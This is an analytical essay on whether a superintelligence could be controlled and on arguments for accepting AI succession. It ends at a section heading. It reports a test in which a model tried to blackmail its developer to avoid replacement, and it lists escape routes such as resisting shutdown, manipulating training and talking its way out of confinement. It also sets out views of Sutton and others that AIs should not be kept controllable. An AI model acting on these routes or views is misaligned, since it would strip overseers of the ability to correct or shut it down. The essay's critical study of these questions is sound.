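# Whether a superintelligence far beyond humans could be controlled, and whether people should accept it if not

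## The argument, step by step

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what would follow if somebody built one. One argument in that debate holds that AI that improves itself will at some point become impossible for humans to control, so people should accept it. This can be called the "escape-velocity argument", after the speed a projectile needs to leave a planet for good, though no work has that title. Most of the writers who contributed to the argument defended only part of it.

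In full, it has five steps:

1. A machine that can design machines will design better ones, and those will design better ones again.
2. The process will leave humans as far behind as plants or insects are behind humans.
3. A lesser mind cannot control a mind so far ahead of it.
4. Nobody can prevent this.
5. Resistance is therefore futile, and people should accept what comes.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions, and evidence could count for or against each of them, but they belong to different subjects. Whether machines will design better machines is an engineering question. Step 4, the inevitability claim that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, is a forecast about governments and companies, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on it.

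Step 5 combines a prediction, "resistance is futile," with a recommendation, "people should accept it." The prediction only sums up those in the previous two steps. A person could agree with every prediction and still reject the recommendation. The shift from one to the other is easy to miss because "futile" already sounds like advice.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats a similar argument as a "conjunctive chain", meaning that its conclusion depends on every step being true. Someone who gave each of the four predictions an 80% chance, and thought them independent, should give all four together about a 41% chance. The predictions are probably not independent, since very fast self-improvement would make both control and prevention harder. The combined chance is therefore likely higher than 41%, but still below 80%, and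 confidence in one step is not enough to justify confidence in the next.

### The physics of the image

A ball thrown upward slows, stops and falls back. If the thrower could launch it fast enough it would slow forever without stopping. Escape velocity is the lowest launch speed for which this happens, ignoring air resistance:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2GM}{r}}$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the planet and $r$ the distance from its centre at launch. At the Earth's surface the result is about 11.2 kilometres per second.

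The formula comes from a sum of work. At distance $x$ the planet pulls on an object of mass $m$ with a force $GMm/x^2$. Lifting the object from $r$ to an unlimited distance therefore takes

$$\int_r^\infty \frac{GMm}{x^2}\,dx = \frac{GMm}{r}$$

which is finite, although the journey is endless, because the pull weakens so quickly on the way out. Setting the object's energy of motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, equal to that amount gives the escape velocity. If the pull stayed as strong as it is at the surface, every further metre would cost the same again and every projectile would come back. Weakening by itself is not enough either. With a pull that fell off as $1/x$ instead of $1/x^2$, the total work would still be infinite and no launch speed would do.

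In the argument about AI, distance stands for the capability gap, meaning how far a system's abilities exceed those of the people meant to control it, and gravity stands for their hold on the system. The analogy therefore implies that this hold weakens as the gap grows, and fast enough that a finite amount of self-improvement would free the machine permanently. Nobody has a law for human oversight comparable to the one physicists have for gravity, and there are reasons to doubt that oversight would depend on the gap alone. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that the imminent danger depends much more on how much critical infrastructure a system controls than on how intelligent it is. On its account, even a machine that could manipulate people would still have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints. The paper concedes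 that these barriers would fail if a system got around them before anyone mounted countermeasures and acted as soon as it had control.

The image is also misleading because escape velocity applies to a projectile that coasts after launch. A rocket with enough fuel can leave the Earth at walking pace. A machine that keeps improving itself looks more like the rocket, so the argument doesn't depend on a threshold speed. Slow, sustained improvement would eventually open the same gap, but it would give people more time to respond. The image leaves out that possibility because a planet cannot respond.

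The image also gives no evidence about whether the launch must happen. The figure of 11.2 kilometres per second applies to what happens after someone has launched an object at that speed, so step 4 needs separate evidence.

### From Good to Vinge

Worry about control is older than the argument. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. He imagined keeping them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humans should still feel greatly humbled.

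The classic statement of step 1 is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

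If the machine surpasses people at "all" intellectual tasks, it surpasses them at machine design by definition. On the looser and now more usual definition, "nearly every" task, machine design might be among the exceptions, so somebody has to show that it is not. The definition also yields only one round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left the repetition implicit, with each AI system doing the research that produces a more capable one. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and it has begun in a small way. AI helps write the code for new AI systems and has found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices. But the same essay uses the term broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fade, so recursive self-improvement can happen without leading to step 2.

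Good's own argument stopped at the intelligence explosion. He wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would need its good will before they had any control over it, since advice from a machine without good will would be worth little. In a 1959 lecture he had instead emphasised giving such machines the aim of serving human beings. He left open whether either approach would work. He still favoured going ahead because he believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, as he asserted at the start of the 1965 paper, and not because he thought opposition was hopeless.

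Steps 3 and 4 came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, who spoke at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the shock that forms in aerodynamics as a flow accelerates through a critical speed.

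Vinge's case against control was a reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected superhuman machines soon but thought that people could confine them and use their results safely. In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and only a little data passes in and out. Three weeks for them would be more than 57,000 years for you. Vinge argued that over time you would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

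The thought experiment has some force, but it assumes that the masters keep reading and following the advice. It also concerns only a mind that thinks faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would differ in quality, and doubted that a dog's mind, run fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. The comparison with insects depends on strong superhumanity, and he admitted it was hard to say anything precise about that.

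Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. He did not argue that the rules themselves would fail. This part of his case for step 3 therefore depends on step 4, and a way to restrain the competition would weaken both.

He again based step 4 on rivalry. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else gets it first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, using his own name for the runaway, and he thought this would hold even if every government on Earth were in deadly fear of it. He allowed that the Singularity might not be possible, in which case computer hardware would level off in the early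 2000s because nobody could automate its design.

Vinge argued that people could neither prevent the event nor confine it, but he did not tell them to give in. "We are the initiators," he wrote. He compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger however large it is. People remain free to set the initial conditions, even if the right nudge is hard to identify. The best outcome he could picture was one in which humans became their own successors.

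The blog Wait But Why (2015) later illustrated the gap by drawing intelligence as a staircase. It places chimpanzees a short way below people, yet a chimpanzee can never understand that someone builds skyscrapers. A machine near the top would be as far above people as people are above ants, and could spend years trying to teach them even the smallest part of what it knows and still fail. This argument is about whether people could understand such a machine, and it takes a further step to conclude that they could not control it.

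Hans-Georg Michna comes close to making the whole argument in *Transition* (2001), a Berlin conference lecture that he was still editing in 2016. He holds that once a machine combines high intelligence with a desire to expand, machines will improve themselves explosively and take control. He puts the chance of preventing a takeover in the long run, "say, until 2100", at zero, barring a catastrophe that returns humanity to the stone age. He then argues that since people cannot know whether the change is for better or worse, "we might as well stay on course". He bases this on ignorance of the outcome rather than on the futility of resistance. But he also says that he cannot really answer the question, and goes on to recommend monitoring groups and as much delay as people can manage. By contrast, the scientist James Lovelock and the computer scientist Richard Sutton both welcome the outcome.

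### Control and alignment

Step 3 depends on what "control" means. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has argued against building superintelligence, holds that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can comprehend it, modify its goals, set boundaries to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Turing's switch would provide only the last of these abilities.

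Other definitions of control are less strict. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes control from comprehension and instruction, and defines it as the ability to retain or regain command of a situation, especially after the other two have failed. If engineers cannot follow what a machine is doing but can reliably unplug it, they control it by this definition but not by Aguirre's, which requires all five properties. Step 3 is therefore much easier to establish on Aguirre's definition, because a gap too wide for humans to understand the machine is enough, even if they can still unplug it.

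Statements of step 3 also vary in strength. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects many of them in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). According to one, humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so if people stop being the smartest on the planet, it is "possible" that they will also cede control. According to another, superintelligences are by definition smarter than people, so people would not understand them and "therefore could not control them". The escape-velocity argument requires something like the second claim, but the comparison with tigers supports only the first.

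*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people rather than the machine. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and at different levels, and people can lose some of it through AI far below superintelligence, without any AI gaining it, so there may be no single moment when an AI escapes control. This definition is broader than control over a machine and closer to the opposite of disempowerment, which is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future.

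Alignment is separate from control. A system is aligned if its aims fit what people want, whether or not people could overrule it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* treats obedience and sovereignty as different types of alignment, and a sovereign system would not take orders. Older literature often groups control and alignment together. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "control problem" as including both methods that limit what a machine can do, such as confining it or running it on inferior hardware, and methods that shape its aims.

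Corrigibility lies between the two. A corrigible system cooperates with shutdown and with changes to its goals even though it has incentives to resist. A corrigible superintelligence would be a counterexample to step 3, since the greater mind would cooperate with the lesser mind's control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls it an open research question whether anyone can build corrigibility into a system capable enough to resist.

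### What "resistance" can mean

The word "resistance" in "resistance is futile" covers at least three activities. People might prevent the machine from being built. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and a US-China agreement as ways to gain time. People might instead let somebody build the machine but keep it under control. Or they might lose control and try to regain it.

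Even if one of these is futile, the others may not be. If nobody could control a superintelligence but governments could stop anyone from building one, it would make sense to stop it, which is roughly Aguirre's position. If someone is certain to build one but it can be controlled, then effort should go into controlling it, as Drexler thought.

The argument also assumes that a loss of control would be permanent, though this premise is not among its five steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that one school of thought generally holds that once someone activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment, people can never reassert control over it or change its goals. The usual reason is that the machine would work to prevent them. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists ways it might do so, including resisting correction or shutdown,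 manipulating the training process and trying to escape from the environment in which it runs. Whether a system does these things depends on its goals as well as its abilities, so a wide capability gap alone does not make the loss permanent. The escape-velocity image leaves out the role of goals, because a projectile above 11.2 kilometres per second stays away whatever anyone intended.

Beliefs about whether superintelligence can be stopped can affect whether it is. If enough officials and engineers become convinced that nobody can stop it, fewer of them will try, which alone makes the forecast more likely to come true. One question in the *Clearer Thinking* episode is whether resignation is itself part of the danger.

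## The case for accepting succession

Succession means that control over the future passes from humans to AI, or to humans who have merged with it. Some people who expect succession think it would be good, or at least nothing to fear, and a few of them were arguing this decades before chatbots were common. They disagree about why, and about how much people would lose.

### Two kinds of life on one cool planet

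James Lovelock was the British scientist behind Gaia theory, which holds that living things together regulate conditions on Earth to keep it habitable. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract in Nautilus from his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that beings able to design and build themselves will arise from existing AI systems and will soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, although they would consist of engineered materials rather than a mixture of flesh and machine, and he regards them as the next product of Darwinian evolution.

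Lovelock accepts that once the cyborgs have established themselves, people will be no more their masters than a pet is in charge of its owner. The cyborgs would probably see people much as people see plants, because they would perceive and act so much faster. He finds negotiation between the two "almost impossible to imagine", so he relies on a shared need rather than a treaty to keep people safe.

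On Lovelock's theory, organic life keeps the Earth from getting too hot. The cyborgs would need the planet cool too, so they would have a reason to keep organic life going. Lovelock concludes that peace will hold, because a war that destroyed organic life would harm the cyborgs as well.

This argument supports sparing organic life as a whole, and Lovelock extends it to people rather quickly. Forests and ocean plankton help keep the Earth cool, while people are now warming it. Cyborgs that wanted a stable climate could keep the plankton and do without the people. They would also need organic life only until they found another way to cool the planet or stopped depending on it. Lovelock partly concedes this when he writes that they will need the organic world "initially at least". He hopes for a peaceful retirement for humans during the first stage of the change from organic to inorganic life,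 and he expects the new epoch to mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth.

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, makes a similar argument about people. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from Stock's 2026 book, a future AI has no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful to it. That would give the machines a reason to keep people and not just plankton, but this reason too would last only until something else did their work better. Stock also finds it plausible that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them easily, even by accident.

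Lovelock had a different reason, unrelated to human safety, for not fearing the long run. He believed that humans are the only intelligence in the universe, because any earlier one would have built cyborgs and astronomers would by now see signs of them everywhere. If so, only cyborgs could carry on understanding the universe after people. He compared humans to the early photosynthesizing organisms that created the conditions for later life, and thought people should feel proud as well as sad. He saw "a small chance" that the cyborgs would complete whatever purpose the universe has. His argument relies on the disputed idea that the universe exists to produce intelligent life. The lack of visible cyborgs also has other possible explanations, such as that earlier civilisations existed but never built them.

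### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from 2025, he gives four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
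2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that control will pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. His argument is more modest than the escape-velocity argument. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it would work just as well if each step took a century. He claims only that power gradually passes to the more intelligent, not that a lesser mind can never control a greater one. Showing that self-improvement will be slow would therefore refute Good and Vinge's claim of a runaway, but not Sutton's conclusion.

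Most of the doubt concerns the first and last steps of Sutton's argument. Step 1 describes the world today, but the conclusion follows only if it stays true until somebody builds a superintelligence. Step 1 also has to rule out narrower agreements, since governments that disagree about nearly everything can still agree to ban one thing, though that doesn't show they could do so in this case. Step 4 is plausible when comparing humans with other animals, but much weaker among humans, because wealth, votes, armies and inheritance all give power to people who aren't especially clever. Sutton offered no evidence for this step in the interview, and Patel, who accepted all four steps, didn't ask for any.

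They disagreed about how to feel. Sutton thinks people have reason to be pleased. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and designing an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. He also asks people to consider succession from the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Until now, the most interesting things on Earth have been replicators. Parents can make a child without understanding how its intelligence works, so they can do little to redesign it. People who understood intelligence well enough to design a mind could change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction doesn't allow, and the minds they designed could design others.

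This reason for pride depends on people understanding what they build. Patel objected that power might go very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". Sutton's own research makes this objection harder to answer. He expects the most capable systems to learn from experience, and an engineer can understand a learning method without understanding what a system has learned by it. If researchers reached superintelligence that way, succession would happen without the age of design that Sutton wants to celebrate.

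His other reason is kinship. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or regard them as strangers and be horrified. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. On this view, Turing's off switch would be an insult even if it worked. So Sutton doubts both that people will keep control and that they should want it. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

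The quotation comes from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The label fits Sutton less well in the longer interview with Patel, where he allows that succession could turn out badly and says people should try to make the future good. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, so kinship alone is no reason to feel comfortable about handing over power. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and added that people should seek change that is voluntary rather than imposed on them.

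This principle seems hard to reconcile with the four steps. If succession is inevitable, nobody can refuse it. Individuals might still choose whether to augment themselves, but those who declined would have no choice about living in a world controlled by more intelligent beings.

Sutton could reply that people have no such choice now. Daniel Faggella's podcast episode on him, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", and Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him readier for change. But the fact that a typical citizen has little influence doesn't show that humans as a whole have little. The people who command the bombs are human, and other humans can sometimes vote them out or overthrow them, an ability that succession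 would end too.

### Competition and a pension for everyone

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked out a gentler version by the early 1990s, and put dates on it. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, begins with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He compared it with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a machine would need about a billion computations a second to do the same job. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him ten thousand times as much:

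$$10^9 \times 10^4 = 10^{13} \text{ computations per second}$$

This was about a million times the power of a personal computer in 1994. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would catch up in forty years. Moravec therefore expected robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040, after earlier generations comparable to reptiles, mammals and primates. The general-purpose robots he expected in factories and some homes between 2000 and 2010 did not arrive on time.

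In Moravec's account, competition among companies drives the change. Robots do the work better and more cheaply, so companies replace their workers, and they have to keep inventing new products to beat their rivals. People without jobs can't buy what the robots make. Moravec thought voters would respond by taxing the robot industries and paying the money out through social security, lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth and the whole human race was on a pension. "I really see no alternative but retirement," he said at about the same time in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, meaning retirement from work, and he thought the trick was to handle it gracefully. People at their best would be no match for the machines, so there would be little point in giving them strong incentives to work harder.

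On Earth, Moravec's retired humans keep a good deal of control. Only humans vote, they set the taxes and laws, and as customers they decide which companies survive. Engineers would build corporate law into the companies' software, including clauses that require law-abiding companies to suppress any that go rogue. Moravec had few qualms about keeping "very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", since a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. This contradicts step 3 of the escape-velocity argument. He expected a less intelligent electorate to govern much more intelligent machines, because voters would have a say in what the machines wanted.

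Moravec did not think this would work everywhere. He considered compounding superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth", so anyone who wished to grow beyond broad human limits would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including the vote and the pension, and leave the planet with a severance payment. These "Exes" would compete in space, untaxed, alongside company divisions whose parent firms had failed. The laws built into the former companies would matter less as they redesigned themselves. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter and useful thoughts reused.

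The weak point is that the machines beyond Earth may not stay there. Moravec suggests extending the police clauses to a planetary defence, but tame machines on a slow, heavily taxed Earth would then have to hold off wild ones that he expects to develop faster. A passage from his next book, which Blair printed with the interview, describes thinking matter spreading outwards as fast as any warning could travel and absorbing whole biospheres. Their inhabitants might carry on inside it as simulations without noticing, which Moravec counted as a secure future for them. If that is what happens when a planetary defence fails, the pension is only a stage on the way to succession.

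### The thermodynamic argument

Moravec treated competition as a fact about companies, while effective accelerationism ("e/acc") treats it as a consequence of physics. The movement favours faster technological progress and opposes most attempts to slow it. Its early statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is a list of points by a small group of writers, one of whom goes by Beff.

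They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into useless forms. Matter that absorbs free energy from its surroundings can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it and turning it into entropy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this. Life is good at it because it copies itself. Intelligence is better because it finds new sources of energy, and an intelligent civilisation that spreads to the stars would be better still. They want to follow this tendency, which they call the "will of the universe", and speed it up.

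The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem that they name after the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In one form it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{its reversal})} = e^{\Delta S / k}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the total entropy that the process produces and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore far more likely to run forwards than backwards, which is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal. To compare two different futures, you'd also need to know how readily each could come about and how easily it could revert, and entropy alone doesn't settle that. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a forest does, and nobody takes this to mean that the universe prefers fires. The e/acc writers could answer that a civilisation lasts longer than a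 fire and finds more fuel. That may be right, but it's a claim about civilisations, which the theorem doesn't supply.

The writers base their case against regulation on a different theorem, from the biologist Ronald Fisher. Under this theorem, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They extend this to companies and markets, arguing that regulation slows adaptation by making companies more alike, and that regulators understand too little of a chaotic economy to steer it well. But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at leaving descendants. A market with high variance would adapt quickly to whatever it rewarded, which might not include keeping people alive.

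The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that its writers don't care whether minds run on cells or silicon. Some of them, including Beff, call themselves post-humanists and think consciousness has to move to non-biological materials to spread beyond the Earth. The writers dismiss the worry that unconscious machines would replace conscious people, arguing that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. This argument requires consciousness to be useful for gathering resources, which they assert but don't show.

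Although e/acc writers talk of the universe's will, they believe regulation slows technology down, which is why they oppose it. They think a static civilisation would lose to an adaptive one on long enough timescales, but that resistance is effective enough in the meantime to be worth fighting.

### A successor that deserves it

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, argues that people should accept succession only by a "worthy successor". He means an AI so far beyond humans, and in more than just power, that people would want it to take their place.

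Faggella has interviewed a long series of guests on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, about what would make a successor worthy, and they disagree. The cosmologist Martin Rees gives consciousness as the condition. According to Faggella's summary of that episode, *Martin Rees*, Rees argues that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that build their own successors. For Rees, the tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing the human species as such. The philosopher David Pearce told Faggella in a September 2026 episode that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out the biology of suffering throughout the living world. The two standards could easily conflict, since a conscious AI that was indifferent to pain might meet Rees's but would fail Pearce's.

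Faggella's own standard is harder to pin down. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises it as a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside, for the sake of something Faggella calls "potentia". Shapiro, a commentator who no longer holds this kind of view, takes the word to mean the spark of life, "as far as I can tell".

Faggella also organised an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that even supporters of succession think few people share their view.

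Faggella's condition has practical consequences that the thermodynamic argument lacks. If only a conscious successor is acceptable, people need to be able to tell whether a machine is conscious before they hand anything over, and to refuse one that isn't. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Until a worthy successor appears, someone who takes the condition seriously would want much the same control over AI as someone who rejects succession altogether.

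It also matters who the successors would be. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want AI to replace humanity from people who want humans to transform themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres opposes both, and complains that journalists notice only the first group, although biological humans would be replaced either way. Sutton's and Moravec's conclusions cover both possibilities. Moravec thought that whether humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself depended on your point of view. The distinction matters for consent, because individuals can choose whether to upload themselves, as Moravec's Exes do, but not whether AI replaces the species.

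### Three kinds of acceptance

These writers accept succession because they think it is inevitable, would be good, or is safer than fighting. Several give more than one of these reasons. One way to separate the reasons is to ask how far each would still hold if someone showed that governments could stop superintelligence from being built.

If succession could be prevented, the argument for accepting it as inevitable would lapse. Sutton's four steps are an argument of this kind, and so is Moravec's remark about having no alternative to retirement. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports an especially pure case, from a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a superintelligence to rule over people permanently and thought that nobody could now stop this, though he was helping to bring it about. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was much better than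 everyone dying, which was what he feared most. Teslo also reports that such views are common in San Francisco, but this is an impression she formed after living there for only three weeks.

People who accept succession because they think it would be good could still accept it if it were preventable. Rees's hope for a more diverse future doesn't depend on succession being unstoppable, and neither does Sutton's pride in an age of design or Lovelock's in the cyborgs. The e/acc writers would presumably campaign harder if succession could be prevented. People who accept succession for this reason need a moral argument that a future without humans in charge, or without humans, could be better than one with them, rather than the escape-velocity argument.

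The argument that accepting succession is safer than fighting it is less common and harder to assess. Lovelock suggests that people who want to persist in the new world might do best to think of themselves as something like pets. Sutton made a related case at a Toronto conference in 2023, as Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* He argued that people should not resist the rise of AI, that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs kept in an inferior status might eventually assert their place as successors. He thought that AIs and people could cooperate while having different goals, as people do with one another, though he didn't want some systems, such as self-driving cars, to have this freedom. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* extends the argument to politics and recommends decentralised cooperation over centralised control based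 on fear.

At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google supported Sutton, saying that history has virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. People have driven many species extinct by hunting them or taking their land, so his claim is true at best of deliberate extermination. Sutton's advice also works only if the machines treat people according to how people have treated them. Lovelock's cyborgs would spare organic life because they needed a cool planet, however people had treated them, and at some point they would stop needing it. The danger of fighting a superintelligence is a reason to avoid war with one that exists, but it isn't a reason to build one. If governments could prevent superintelligence, people would never have to choose between fighting it and accommodating it.

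## The case that it could not be controlled and so should not be built

Lovelock and Sutton expect people to lose control to more intelligent machines, and neither wants to prevent it. Other writers make the same prediction and conclude that nobody should build such a machine. Unlike Lovelock and Sutton, they think that people would lose something they ought to keep, perhaps their lives, and that people still have a choice.

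Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) is the fullest argument that a superintelligence could not be controlled. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argues that meaningful control of a superintelligence, which he defines demandingly, is "essentially unattainable". He expects that people would lose a contest with a system that resisted them, and that even a willing system would be too fast and too complex for them to direct. Competition would also erode whatever control they had. The paper recommends no policies, but Aguirre argues for some elsewhere.

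### A contest with a stronger opponent

*Control Inversion* describes control of a superintelligence as inherently adversarial. People would be competing with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and Aguirre thinks they would lose no matter what constraints they started with.

This argument depends on the system having a reason to resist control. Aguirre gives one in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025). A system can achieve almost any goal better if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Aguirre said that systems were trying to avoid shutdown more often as they became more capable. He cited a test that Anthropic had just reported, in which a model learned of a plan to replace it and eventually tried to blackmail the developer. He said earlier models hadn't done this because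 they weren't clever enough to think of it.

Tests like this are decent evidence that the incentive is real. They are weaker evidence that people must lose, since the testers set up the situation and caught the model. The argument relies heavily on the phrase "whatever constraints they began with", but a brilliant prisoner with no tools, visitors or post may stay in the cell for life. Aguirre could answer that nobody would spend billions on a superintelligence and then cut it off from the world. That is probably right, but it is a point about what builders would choose to do rather than what is possible. The argument from conflict also doesn't apply to a corrigible system, because it wouldn't be an opponent.

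### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's next argument does not assume conflict. He imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, weeks of work go by while the chief executive sleeps. The staff mean well, but they find ways to work around him so that the company can run at its own pace. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive". He co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has no obvious interest in being persuaded.

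The conversion is simple multiplication:

| The chief executive's time | The company's time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 hours' sleep | 16 days 16 hours |
| 1 week | 50 weeks |
| 1 year | 50 years |

On the first morning he can still do much of his job. An employee asks him which of two factories to close, and the ten minutes he spends thinking are a full working day for the employee. That is tolerable if questions are rare, but suppose that at normal speed he settled 20 a day over 250 working days, or 5,000 a year. A year for the company is now 7.3 days for him. If he works on five of those days, he settles 100 questions, and somebody else has to settle the other 4,900, plus any more that arise as the company expands.

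By the first night he can no longer count on being able to intervene in time. He has 3 hours and 22 minutes to notice, understand and act on a crisis that develops over a week of company time. If he is asleep, the crisis is over before he wakes. He can still reverse decisions, but the staff will already have carried out most of them.

After a week of his own time, nearly a year has passed in the company. He can still choose its broad purpose or close it, but for anything in between he depends on the staff's summaries and the options they selected. After a year of his time, everyone he appointed has retired, and people he may never have met have chosen their replacements. He may keep the legal right to shut the company down, but he would have to rely on the staff's reports to judge whether to use it.

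Loyal staff would not try to deceive him, which matters a great deal, but their loyalty doesn't give him more time. Aguirre illustrated this to Greenberg with a worker who runs a thousand times faster than the boss. The boss asks for a new fusion reactor, and the worker wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. Waiting ten minutes for a reply would feel like almost a week to the worker, so the worker guesses. If every guess matches what the boss would have chosen, he gets what he wants because the worker understands and cares about his wishes, which is alignment, but he has controlled very little. Each generation of staff in the company must also pass its loyalty on to the next, and AI systems that designed their own successors would have to do the same.

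The obvious remedy is to make the company wait for the chief executive's decisions. Aguirre accepts that a system which has to keep coming back for guidance runs at human speed, but the delay may be smaller than that suggests. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of staff work and 20 decisions, each of which takes the chief executive an hour. If the staff work 50 times faster than ordinary people, their work takes 20 hours and his decisions take another 20, for a total of 40. An ordinary company would need 1,020 hours. He can make all 20 decisions and still finish about 25 times sooner, so "impossible" is too strong as far as speed alone is concerned.

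But a rival that didn't consult its chief executive would finish in 20 hours. If the project needed 200 decisions, the rival would be 11 times as fast. So whether a chief executive can keep control without falling too far behind depends on who else is in the market.

Aguirre's claim also covers complexity and depth as well as speed, and waiting wouldn't help if the chief executive couldn't understand a question however long he had. His answer would then be a guess or a copy of the staff's recommendation. Aguirre gives a more extreme example, in which a loyal AI serves a potted fern. The arithmetic of the slow chief executive can't show how large the gap in understanding would be, because he is as clever as his staff.

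### How competition wears control away

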